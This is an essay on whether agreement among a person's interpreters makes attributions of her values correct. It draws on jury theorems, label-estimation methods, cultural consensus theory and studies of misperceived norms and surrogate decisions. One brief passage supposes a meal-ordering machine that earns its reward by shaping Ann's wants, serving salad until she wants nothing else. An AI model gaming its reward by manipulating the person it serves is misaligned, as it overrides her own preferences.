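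In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples, so she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. The memory that she likes apples is itself an attribution of a preference, and it helps cause the behaviour that fits it. If Ann's family call her a dieter often enough for her to remember it whenever she sees cake, she will tend to do what dieters do.

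Leibo and colleagues rest their case on five broad regularities: norms vary with context, are largely arbitrary, mostly work automatically, can change quickly, and depend on approval and disapproval. They cite many studies, including one that found attitudes changed when American states legalised same-sex marriage. They acknowledge that theories based on maximising rewards may explain many of the same facts, but argue that theirs is better because it is simpler. Its simplicity is hard to judge, since their model needs no list of preferences but does need a network that has already absorbed a culture. In any case, evidence that norms shape behaviour doesn't show that a community's verdict about a particular person is correct.

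### Causing and agreeing

A banknote is money because people accept it as money. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail is false when it starts, and becomes true only if enough customers believe it and withdraw their savings. On the constitutive reading, agreement makes an attribution of values correct in the same way that acceptance makes a banknote money. The work on shaping suggests that an attribution is more like the rumour, in that agreement can make a false one correct only by changing the values it describes.

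Suppose Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger all decide that she wants to avoid cake, but never tell her and treat her exactly as before. If their agreement makes the attribution correct, she wants to avoid cake, but if attributions come true by shaping people, nothing about her has changed. Shaping also takes time. Ann's family might turn her into a keen dieter by Christmas, but that would not mean she was one when she ate the cake.

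Shaping can also change what people do without changing what they want. Ann might refuse cake in front of her family and eat it when she is alone. Even if she refused it everywhere, it might be because she wants to avoid cake or only because she wants to be the person her family describes. If the designers of the machine that orders her meals rewarded it whenever its beliefs about Ann proved correct, it could earn the reward by learning what she wants, or by serving her salad until she stopped wanting anything else.

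### When Ann disagrees

Suppose Ann tells everyone that she wanted the cake, enjoyed it, and called herself a dieter only because they kept calling her one. They still think she wants to diet and is making excuses.

If agreement makes attributions correct, Ann is wrong about herself, and her objection is only one opinion against many. Kripke's account is less harsh about her wants, but it could still exclude her, because he says that someone who persistently deviates in enough respects cannot take part in the life of the community. That is plausible for a man who keeps answering 5, because nobody could do business with him. But Ann uses the word "want" just as her family does. She disagrees with them only about herself, and she knows herself unusually well.

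A conventionalist would do better to appeal to the community's rules than to its verdicts. Wright notes that people ordinarily treat a person as an authority on her own intentions, which she knows without inferring them from what she does. If that is one of the shared rules about wants, Ann's family may be breaking it, and the convention could support her against everyone else. But the conventionalist then has to explain what makes this the rule. Chess players who all overlook an illegal move can consult a rulebook, but there is no rulebook for wants. If the rule is just whatever people generally do, a community that always overrules people like Ann has a different rule and makes no mistake in doing so.

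On McGeer's view, Ann may have broken a commitment she made when she announced the diet. Her family can fairly ask her to keep it or take it back. But a broken commitment doesn't show that she still wants to diet, any more than a broken promise shows that someone still wants to keep it.

Leibo and colleagues deny that people simply conform. A person has several identities, and a situation can bring out any of them, so Ann may have eaten the cake as a guest at a celebration and refused it at dinner as a patient. Her wants would then come from her culture whether or not she agreed with her family. But her own memories and habits would produce those wants, and her whole family could be mistaken about them.

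## When does agreement count as evidence?

On the evidential reading, agreement among Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger makes it more likely that they are right about her. How much more likely depends on how often each is right about people and whether they tend to be wrong about the same people.

### Independent judges

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the first theorem about this in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he considered a group that takes a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that three judges are each right about 80 per cent of people, and that whether one judge is right about someone has no bearing on whether the others are. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

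0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges decide independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges the figure is 98.8 per cent, and it approaches 100 as the group grows. The same happens, more slowly, if each judge is right only 51 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single judge. With three judges who are each right 20 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 10.4 per cent of the time.

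Once the judges have voted, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Suppose that a lapse and a deliberate treat were equally likely before anyone spoke. If all three judges say that Ann lapsed, the probability that she did is 98.5 per cent. If they split two to one, it is 80 per cent, the same as if only one judge had spoken, because the dissenter cancels out one of the others. The size of the group makes no difference once the margin is known. Fourteen judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time give a correct majority 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but after a vote of eight to six the majority has only an 84.5 per cent chance of being right.

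Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes. Someone who holds the constitutive reading, on which agreement makes an attribution correct, therefore can't appeal to the theorem. On that reading, a unanimous group is right by definition, so there is no probability to calculate.

### Judges who err together

People can make the same mistake without influencing one another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but their votes can still have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts or the same noisy room (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ann's doctor and the stranger may never have met, but both heard her announce a diet. If she didn't mean it, both will probably be wrong. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) distinguishes four senses in which opinions can be independent,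 and argues that which one applies depends on how people interact and what causes their opinions.

Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 1 if they are always wrong about the same people. Averaging the verdicts of n independent judges divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of judges has correlation r, averaging divides it only by

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so this is the number of independent judges that the group is worth. The table gives this effective number for groups of three sizes.

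| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

When the correlation r between judges is 0.3, a thousand judges provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones. Ten provide as much as 2.7, so the other 990 add very little. A group of any size provides no more evidence than 1/r independent judges.

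The effective number describes averages and doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that groups with the same correlations between pairs of judges can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

In the first, all the judges follow a shared cue half the time, such as what the person has announced, and the cue is right about 80 per cent of people. The rest of the time they judge independently, and each is again right about 80 per cent of people. A very large group is almost always right when its members judge independently, but only as good as the cue when they follow it:

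0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

No number of judges can raise the majority above 90 per cent.

In the second example, each judge separately tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the cue. When the cue is right, 90 per cent of the judges are right on average. When it is wrong, the half who follow it are wrong, as are a fifth of the rest, so only 40 per cent are right. A large majority is therefore right exactly when the cue is right, which is 80 per cent of the time, no better than a single judge. Yet the correlation between two judges is only 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the first example. Voting theorists call this an opinion-leader model, and the leader here is Ann's announcement. Karge (2026) translates such models into covariances and correlations in *Bridging Dependence*.

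Holding the common causes fixed doesn't rescue Condorcet's conclusion, even if it makes the interpreters' errors independent. Among all the dieters who announced a diet they didn't mean, for example, the doctor's errors might be independent of the stranger's, but both are usually wrong about these dieters, so adding interpreters would only make the majority more reliably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that allows for such cases. It assumes that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead people, and concludes that larger groups are more likely to be right, but only up to a limit. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

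Dependence can also help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes Krishna Ladha's result that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate, even if some voters know little. If Ann's sister tended to be wrong about people the doctor got right, each could make up for the other's mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To apply any of these formulas to Ann, we would need to know how often her interpreters are right. Statisticians have methods for estimating this from the judges' answers alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records, which contain measurement errors and for which the patient's true response may be unknown.

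Suppose Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger each judge the same hundred dieters who ate cake, and say whether each one lapsed or wanted the cake. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every dieter belongs to one of the two classes, and that each judge has fixed error rates for each class. It also assumes that once the true class is given, the judges' answers are independent. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. If w is the share of dieters who lapsed, the probability of any set of answers about one dieter is

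P(answers) = w × P(answers | lapsed) + (1 − w) × P(answers | wanted it)

and each of the two conditional probabilities is a product with one factor for each judge.

The calculation starts with a guess at the judges' error rates and uses it to estimate how likely each dieter is to have lapsed, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) note in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that this procedure can get stuck on an inferior solution, and show how to find a better starting point by dividing the judges into three groups and comparing the groups' answers.

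Even the best solution has an exact rival. The table shows two accounts of the sister's and the doctor's judgements.

| | First account | Swapped account |
|---|---|---|
| Dieters who lapsed | 60% | 40% |
| Sister says "lapsed" about those who did | 80% | 30% |
| Sister says "lapsed" about those who wanted the cake | 30% | 80% |
| Doctor says "lapsed" about those who did | 90% | 20% |
| Doctor says "lapsed" about those who wanted the cake | 20% | 90% |

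On the first account, the sister and the doctor both say "lapsed" about 45.6 per cent of the dieters, since

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.456

The swapped account says that everyone the first account classes as a lapsed dieter wanted the cake, and that everyone the first account says wanted the cake is a lapsed dieter. The calculation contains the same two products in the opposite order, so the result is again 0.456. The two accounts also match on the probability of every other combination of answers, and they would still match with more judges and more dieters. Reversing every true answer along with every judge's pattern of errors leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so the data can't show whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong.

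People who use these methods know this, and choose between the two accounts by assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) refers to an "inherent ±1 sign ambiguity" and assumes that more than half the classifiers do better than chance. Zhang and colleagues assume that, on average within each of their three groups, judges are more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) builds in the assumption by starting from the guess that nearly every annotator labels nearly everything correctly, so the calculation converges to the solution near that guess.

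### How far the comparison with reversed wants goes

Swapping the labels is much like reversing the signs of both a planner and a reward function, because neither changes anything observable. More data therefore can't show which version is correct. An interpreter has to assume that judges mostly recognise what is in front of them in the first case, and that people mostly pursue what they want in the second.

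But Dawid and Skene's model leaves much less ambiguity than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With two classes and at least three judges whose answers carry some information, only two accounts fit if the model's assumptions hold, and one further assumption is enough to choose between them. (With only two informative judges, more accounts would fit. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that in a simpler model, with one reliability score per judge, data from two judges determine only the product of their scores.) Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves every reward function open, so someone who rules out all the reversed ones still has to choose between deliberate Ann, habitual Ann and the lapsed dieter.

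The label swap is also easy to resolve when someone can find out a few of the true answers. If several doctors classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, biopsies of a few lesions would show which account is right. Nobody can do the same for dieters, because finding out what even one dieter wanted requires an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour.

The swap also exchanges only the answers that the judges could choose from. It turns lapsed dieters into people who wanted the cake, but never into people who always aim at the worst outcome. Perverse Ann isn't among the options, so no pattern of answers could count for or against her.

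### Who knows the culture?

Anthropologists have a similar problem when people give different answers to questions about their own culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a solution known as cultural consensus theory. The theory assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone in the group, and that people answer independently of one another given that answer. It also assumes that a person's probability of knowing the answer, called their competence, D, is the same for every question, and that people who don't know an answer guess without favouring either option.

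On a true-false questionnaire, two people give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise. If M is the share of questions on which they match, the product of their competences is

D₁D₂ = 2M − 1

Suppose Ann's sister and her doctor give the same answer to 86 per cent of the questions, the sister and the stranger to 72.5 per cent, and the doctor and the stranger to 70 per cent. The three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the sister's competence, so her competence is 0.9. The doctor's is then 0.8 and the stranger's 0.5.

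The square root of 0.81 could also be −0.9. If all three competences were negative, meaning all three people did worse than guessing, the products would be the same. Romney and colleagues exclude this by allowing only competences between 0 and 1. The same assumption breaks the symmetry in Dawid and Skene's model.

Romney and colleagues tested the theory on 41 students, using 40 general-knowledge questions with known answers. The competences they estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four students, it recovered 37. The one error with all 41 students occurred because most of them thought that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and the method accepted the majority's answer. Romney and colleagues write that one can never completely guard against such errors. The competences estimated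 from agreement were also slightly higher on average than those from the key (0.54 against 0.49), which one would expect if the method sometimes counts a shared mistake as knowledge.

The theory works best where the community's usage settles the answer. Romney and colleagues discuss a study in which James Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with the others also agreed most with their own earlier answers when he asked again, and Boster took this as a sign of knowledge. That is reasonable, since the Aguaruna name for a plant is whatever knowledgeable Aguaruna speakers call it. But people can also repeat a mistake consistently, and community usage doesn't determine what Ann wants. The theory could show what her community believes about people who announce diets. Romney and colleagues say that it applies to shared beliefs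 and not to "idiosyncratic preferences". A later guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, says the method estimates the "culturally appropriate or correct answers", but the culturally appropriate answer about Ann could be incorrect.

### When the minority knows better

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) present a method for cases in which the majority is wrong. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it is a large and important city there. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also expect most people to get it wrong, whereas those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. So Prelec and colleagues ask people to answer the question and to predict how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than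 people predicted, which in this case is no.

The same method could apply to Ann. Suppose that 70 per cent of her acquaintances say she wants to diet, and on average they expect 90 per cent of people to say so. The other 30 per cent have heard that she announced the diet only to please her sister. They know that few others have heard this, so they expect 80 per cent to say she wants to diet. The average prediction is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 per cent. Since only 70 per cent said it, the "surprisingly popular" answer is that she doesn't want to diet.

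Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two cases, one where the correct answer is yes and one where it is no. In both, two thirds of people say yes with a confidence of two thirds, and the rest say no with a confidence of five sixths. Even perfectly rational respondents would answer this way in both cases, so no rule based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

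Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for questions about state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to estimate the prices of paintings. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10 per cent chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each of them. Similarly, if interpreters all assume that a dieter who eats cake has lapsed, they could outvote the evidence about an unusual dieter.

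The method assumes that people's private evidence is independent given the true answer, and that they know how votes would be distributed if each answer were true. The second assumption is a harmless idealisation for state capitals. In Ann's case, people would have to know how many of them would call her a dieter if she wanted to diet, and how many if she didn't. They could know this only if they already knew how wants show up in behaviour, which interpreters have to assume. If everyone had the relationship between wants and behaviour backwards, the surprisingly popular answer would be wrong too.

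Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method on questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened if history had gone differently. But they could test it only on questions with known answers, and they warn that it finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, even though that evidence may be misleading. If Ann told nobody why she announced the diet, the method would have no informed minority to find.

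### Agreement from shared machinery

All three methods assume that judges' answers are independent, conditional on the correct answer. Armstrong explains that people agree because they read one another with the same mental machinery, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

Suppose the shared machinery produces the right reading for 80 per cent of people. Each interpreter reports its reading correctly 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise slips and gives the opposite one. A single interpreter is then right 74 per cent of the time:

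0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Suppose interpreters share a method that picks the right one of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and each independently slips 10 per cent of the time and gives the other answer. Each interpreter is then right 74 per cent of the time. If three agree, the probability that they are right is 79.9 per cent, and if a thousand agree, it is 80 per cent. Someone who mistook the three for independent judges would put it at 95.8 per cent. Agreement has some value here because it makes it unlikely that anyone slipped, but it can't reveal when the shared method was wrong. If interpreters never slipped, they would always agree, whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement would not change the odds.

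Dawid and Skene's method would not detect the problem. The interpreters' answers are independent given what the machinery produces, so the method would treat the machinery's reading as the truth and estimate that each interpreter is right 90 per cent of the time. Romney and colleagues' main check on their assumptions is whether a single underlying factor explains the pattern of agreement. Answers that come from shared machinery would pass that check easily, because the machinery is a single factor.

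Agreement is stronger evidence when the interpreters have different sources of error. If Ann's sister relies on years of shared meals and Ann's doctor relies on what she says in private, a remark that misleads one of them may not mislead the other. If people in Chicago and Mysore agreed about Ann, their agreement would be less likely to come from a shared upbringing, though they could still have inherited the same bias. Texts written by the same interpreters would mostly not add independent evidence.

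To judge how much evidence a particular agreement provides, one would need to know how correlated the interpreters' errors are, and nobody can measure that without knowing when the interpreters were wrong.

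## Have people agreed about others' values and been wrong?

To know when interpreters are wrong, researchers need a criterion other than the interpreters' own verdicts. They usually ask people what they want or support, ask others to guess the answers, and compare the two. Someone who thinks agreement makes an attribution correct can object that a self-report is an interpretation too, and that people may answer to be polite or deceive themselves. The objection is weaker against studies in which researchers collected answers anonymously, paid for good guesses or checked what people did later.

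Ann's sister could be wrong about how many dieters want to avoid cake, or about whether Ann does. She can make either error without the other. If she thinks that 95 dieters in 100 want to avoid cake, she may be right about the number but pick the wrong five as exceptions. Or she may read everyone she knows correctly and still be wrong about dieters in general, because her friends are unusual. Only her errors about particular people are direct evidence of how well she reads behaviour. Most research on widely shared errors is about errors people make about groups.

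### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew about half of his group on average. In an anonymous survey, they said whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had said yes. The closest guess earned a $20 gift card. 87 per cent said yes, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

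Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, which they define as most people privately holding an opinion but believing that most others hold the opposite one. The average man in Riyadh was not quite that wrong. His guess of 63 per cent still puts the majority in favour, so the men's shared error was mostly about the size of the majority. When the researchers phoned three to five months later and asked about the neighbourhood in general, this time without a prize, men who had not learned the true figure put support at only 44 per cent.

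Politeness does not explain the gap. In a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment, which lets people reveal a view without admitting to it. Half the men said how many of three statements about the labour market they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half did the same with the statement about women added to the list. From the difference between the two average counts, an estimated 80 per cent agreed with the added statement, compared with 82 per cent when the researchers asked directly. A list experiment can't detect self-deception, though, because a man who wrongly believes he supports women's work will count that statement too.

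Bursztyn and colleagues also checked behaviour. They told a random half of the men in Riyadh how many in their group had agreed, then offered all the men a choice between a $5 gift card and signing up their wives for a job-matching service. The correction raised sign-ups from 23.5 to 32.0 per cent. Months later, 16.2 per cent of the men who had been told the figure said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8 per cent of the others. The share of wives with such a job was 9.4 per cent in the first group and 7.4 per cent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

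These results suggest that some men had held back because they misjudged their neighbours. They are weaker evidence that every man who said he supported women's work meant it. A man who privately objected but cared about his reputation would also have a reason to sign up once he learned that his neighbours approved. Sign-ups rose by about 11 percentage points even among the 65 men who had said they opposed women's work, although the group was so small that the increase could be due to chance.

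Only about 8 per cent of wives in the sample worked outside the home at the time of the experiment. A man who inferred other husbands' wishes from this would have underestimated their support. Silence may also have misled people. In a later survey of 703 men, those who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 points on average, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by only 4. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that the cause may run the other way, since men who think their friends disapprove may avoid the subject. In either case, a whole neighbourhood can draw the same wrong conclusion from the silence.

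A replication suggests that these men's support for women's work is qualified. In *A Family of Norms*, Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023) surveyed 477 male and female students at a university in Riyadh. These students also underestimated one another's support for letting women work outside the home. But 86 per cent of the men and 77 per cent of the women who answered a further question agreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and their fellow students' guesses of these figures were about right. Correcting the students' guesses about general support did not make their other views more favourable, and made one less favourable. Someone who thought young Saudi men had reservations about working mothers would therefore have been wrong about one survey question and right about another.

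### Support for climate action

The errors about climate policy are larger. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a 2021 survey that asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies. The researchers compared the guesses with national polls that described the policies in the same words. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 129,902 people in 125 countries. The interviewers asked whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country would. The table compares the results with those from Riyadh.

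| Group and statement | Said yes | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Married men in Riyadh: women should be allowed to work outside the home | 87% | 63% |
| Americans: tax fossil fuel companies' carbon and cut other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Americans: generate renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Americans: make all electricity renewable by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Americans: adopt a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
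| 125 countries: would give 1% of income | 69% | 43% |

In Riyadh the average guess was on the correct side of 50 per cent, but on climate the average person mistook a majority for a minority. On each question, between 79 and 88 per cent of Sparkman and colleagues' sample guessed too low, and respondents judged their own state no better than the whole country. In Andre and colleagues' survey, the average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

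These errors may come from how people estimate proportions rather than from a mistaken view of other people. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes surveys in which people overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones, whatever the proportions were about. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess towards the middle. This could account for the whole error in Riyadh, because 63 lies between 87 and 50. If the middle is 50 per cent, it can't account for the whole error about climate, because a pull towards 50 would not lower a guess from 67 to 37.

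The results from the Saudi students also fit this explanation poorly. Only 14 per cent of the men rejected the claim that family life suffers, so guesses pulled towards the middle should have been much too high, yet Alkhuzam and colleagues found them roughly accurate. But they counted a guess as accurate if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth, so a modest pull is still possible.

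Some of the American guesses were probably not firm beliefs. Sparkman and colleagues found that the guesses clustered around 50 and 25 per cent, as one would expect if many people picked a convenient number. People who picked the same number for that reason could agree without having interpreted anyone.

The objection that people misreport their own views has more force here than in Riyadh. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* raises this possibility using list experiments in Germany and the United States. If sceptics hide their views from pollsters, the guesses are less wrong than they look. But about 45 per cent of those who said they supported the carbon tax would have to be insincere to bring support down from 67 per cent to the average guess. That seems too many for politeness alone to explain, though Americans may have been less candid about climate than Saudi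 men were about women's work.

The 69 per cent in Andre and colleagues' survey is harder to take at face value. Interviewers spoke to people by telephone or face to face, and nobody collected the money, so saying yes cost nothing and may have made a good impression. Still, in a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated 43 per cent more real money to a climate charity than those who said they would not, so the question does separate keener people from less keen ones. That doesn't show that 69 per cent would pay every month, and a cynic who guessed 43 per cent might be closer to the number who would.

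People may also underestimate public support. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that average support for climate policies across 63 countries was 72 per cent, but only 57 per cent of participants were willing to share information about climate change on social media. Willingness to share ranged from 18 per cent in Latvia to 93 per cent in Kenya. Someone who judged public support by social media posts could therefore be badly wrong in one country and nearly right in another.

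### Misreadings between political camps

Sparkman and colleagues' results partly fit the expectation that people are worst at reading their political opponents. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats. People who called themselves very conservative underestimated support by 33 points on average, compared with 22 for the very liberal. Sparkman and colleagues attribute the difference to a false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their own view.

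But Democrats also put support for every policy below half. At best, each partisan group's guesses about the nation were close to the true level of support among Republicans alone. The guesses don't establish that Americans attribute Republicans' views to the whole country, because the researchers asked about everybody at once. Suppose a Democrat thinks the country divides evenly between the parties and guesses that 40 per cent of Americans support a carbon tax. She may believe that 80 per cent of Democrats and no Republicans support it, or that 40 per cent of each do. In the first case she thinks Republicans care very little about the climate, and in the second she may be more wrong about Democrats than about Republicans.

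People can misjudge members of their own group. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study which found that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. The men in Riyadh misjudged other men of their own age and neighbourhood.

This is a problem for the argument that people read others accurately because they resemble them. If each man in Riyadh had assumed that the others thought as he did, the 87 per cent who supported women's work would have guessed too high. Supporters guessed, on average, that 18.7 of the other 29 men agreed with women working, which was still too low. Opponents guessed 13.4, so the men may have relied partly on their own views. Resemblance helps only if people rely on it, and these men apparently gave more weight to what they saw, or failed to see, around them.

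No participant in these studies had to say what a particular neighbour or opponent wanted. The studies show that a widely shared belief about a group's values can be false, but people who misjudge a large group may still judge an individual correctly.

### What one patient wants

Medicine provides a more direct test. When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors often ask a relative to decide for her. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the relative should make the decision the patient would have made. Researchers test this by giving a patient and her chosen surrogate, usually a relative, the same imaginary scenario. The patient says what treatment she would want, and the surrogate predicts her answer without hearing it.

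Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and could not breathe without a machine. Surrogates usually knew the patient well, but they predicted the patient's answer correctly only 68 per cent of the time.

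A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how often patients gave the most common answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives the full counts for 200 pairs. In each scenario, the patient has just had a stroke and must choose between two options.

| Choice | Correct predictions | Patients who made the rarer choice | Surrogates who predicted it |
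|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 5 refused the drug | 1 of the 5 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 19 wanted the procedure | 2 of the 19 |
| Drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 43 wanted the trial | 9 of the 43 |

The 96 per cent in the first row is misleading. The surrogates predicted that 195 of the 200 patients would take the drug, and 195 said they would. But the surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would refuse, and wrongly picked out four others. Kappa was only 0.18. In a fourth scenario, about a trial with a more flexible design, it was −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

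These surrogates had a good default, that people who have a stroke want the drug, but little ability to tell who was different.

Surrogates' accuracy varies greatly with the question. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* finds a median of 71 per cent across studies of scenarios that involve cognitive impairment, with a range from 33 to 100. In one of those studies, from 1997, accuracy ranged from 97 per cent in the easiest scenario to 17 per cent in the hardest. If patients had only two answers to choose from, random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A score as low as 17 per cent among 60 pairs is unlikely to be bad luck, so many of the surrogates were probably making the same mistake.

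The evidence is mixed on whether families can solve the problem by talking. In the 1997 study, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher did better than those who had not, and a 1994 study in the same review found higher accuracy among pairs who had already discussed the patient's wishes. But *I Wish I Knew*, which concerns older couples, cites research in which earlier conversations made no significant difference, and in which surrogates whom the patient had formally appointed did no better than others. In some of that work, talking only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know, which suggests that conversation can make interpreters more confident without making them more accurate.

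Surrogates also find it hard to set their own wishes aside. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some of their errors come from differences in how willing the two partners are to take risks. A cautious husband may understand that his wife values living independently but be wrong about which treatment she would choose, and pick a safer one.

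Hospital records differ from patients' wishes even more often than surrogates' judgments do. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which care orders in medical records matched what patients had said they wanted in only 30.2 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence that people misinterpret others' values, because an order can also be wrong when nobody has asked the patient or updated the file.

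### Could the patients be wrong about themselves?

A defender of agreement could say that the surrogates were right and the patients were wrong. A healthy person may not know what she would want in a coma, and not wanting to seem a burden may lead her to say she would refuse a ventilator. There is no private ballot or later behaviour to settle the matter here. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers use imaginary scenarios because they can't find out what patients want once they are incapacitated.

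This is a serious doubt about what people in comas want, but it is a weaker defence of the surrogates. Under substituted judgment, a surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would make if she were capable, and she is capable when she answers. She could still misjudge how she would decide in a real emergency. But to maintain that surrogates never err, a defender would have to hold that the patient was mistaken every time the two disagreed, including about five patients in six in the hardest scenario of the 1997 study.

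Armstrong has a particular reason not to disregard what patients say about themselves, because he would have to give up his claim that people's readings of themselves roughly match other people's readings of them. If he counts what patients say as one reading among others, the readings still did not match in about a third of the reviewed cases, whoever was right.

Each patient in these studies had only one surrogate, so the studies don't directly show a group of people who all agreed about one patient and were all wrong. *Substituted judgment* comes closer, because a close relative and a doctor both predicted whether the same elderly patient would want resuscitation. With enough such pairs, one could count how often both gave the same wrong answer. Still, 195 of the 200 surrogates in the stroke study predicted that the patient would take the drug, including four of the five whose patients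 refused it. A panel drawn from these surrogates would very probably have wrongly agreed that those five patients would take it. So unless all five misreported their own wishes, agreement does not guarantee a correct attribution.

### How informative is a surrogate's verdict?

An attribution can be fallible and still be useful evidence, and the stroke study allows a rough estimate of how useful. Without a surrogate's opinion, the chance that a patient would choose the standard trial is 43 in 200, or 21.5 per cent. Surrogates predicted this choice for 27 patients, 9 of whom did want the trial, so a surrogate's "yes" raises the probability to 33 per cent. A doctor who acted on that "yes" would still enrol twice as many unwilling patients as willing ones.

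A second surrogate would help if the two made their errors independently. Surrogates said "yes" for 9 of the 43 patients who wanted the trial and for 18 of the 157 who did not, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by

(9/43) / (18/157) ≈ 1.83

If two such surrogates agreed that the patient would join the trial, their agreement would multiply the odds of joining by about 3.3 and raise the probability to 48 per cent. The patient would still be slightly more likely to refuse.

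## Does a model trained on human text add anything to human agreement?

Suppose that Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger all think the cake was a lapse, and one of them describes the lunch to a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model's answer is also that Ann lapsed. This looks like a fourth opinion, but according to the circularity charge it is only the same opinion again:

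1. The text that a model learns from records how people interpret one another.
2. Hardly anyone checked those interpretations against what the people in question wanted.
3. A model trained on the text reproduces the interpretations, including the mistaken ones.
4. The model's agreement with people therefore confirms nothing.

Wittgenstein compared this sort of mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

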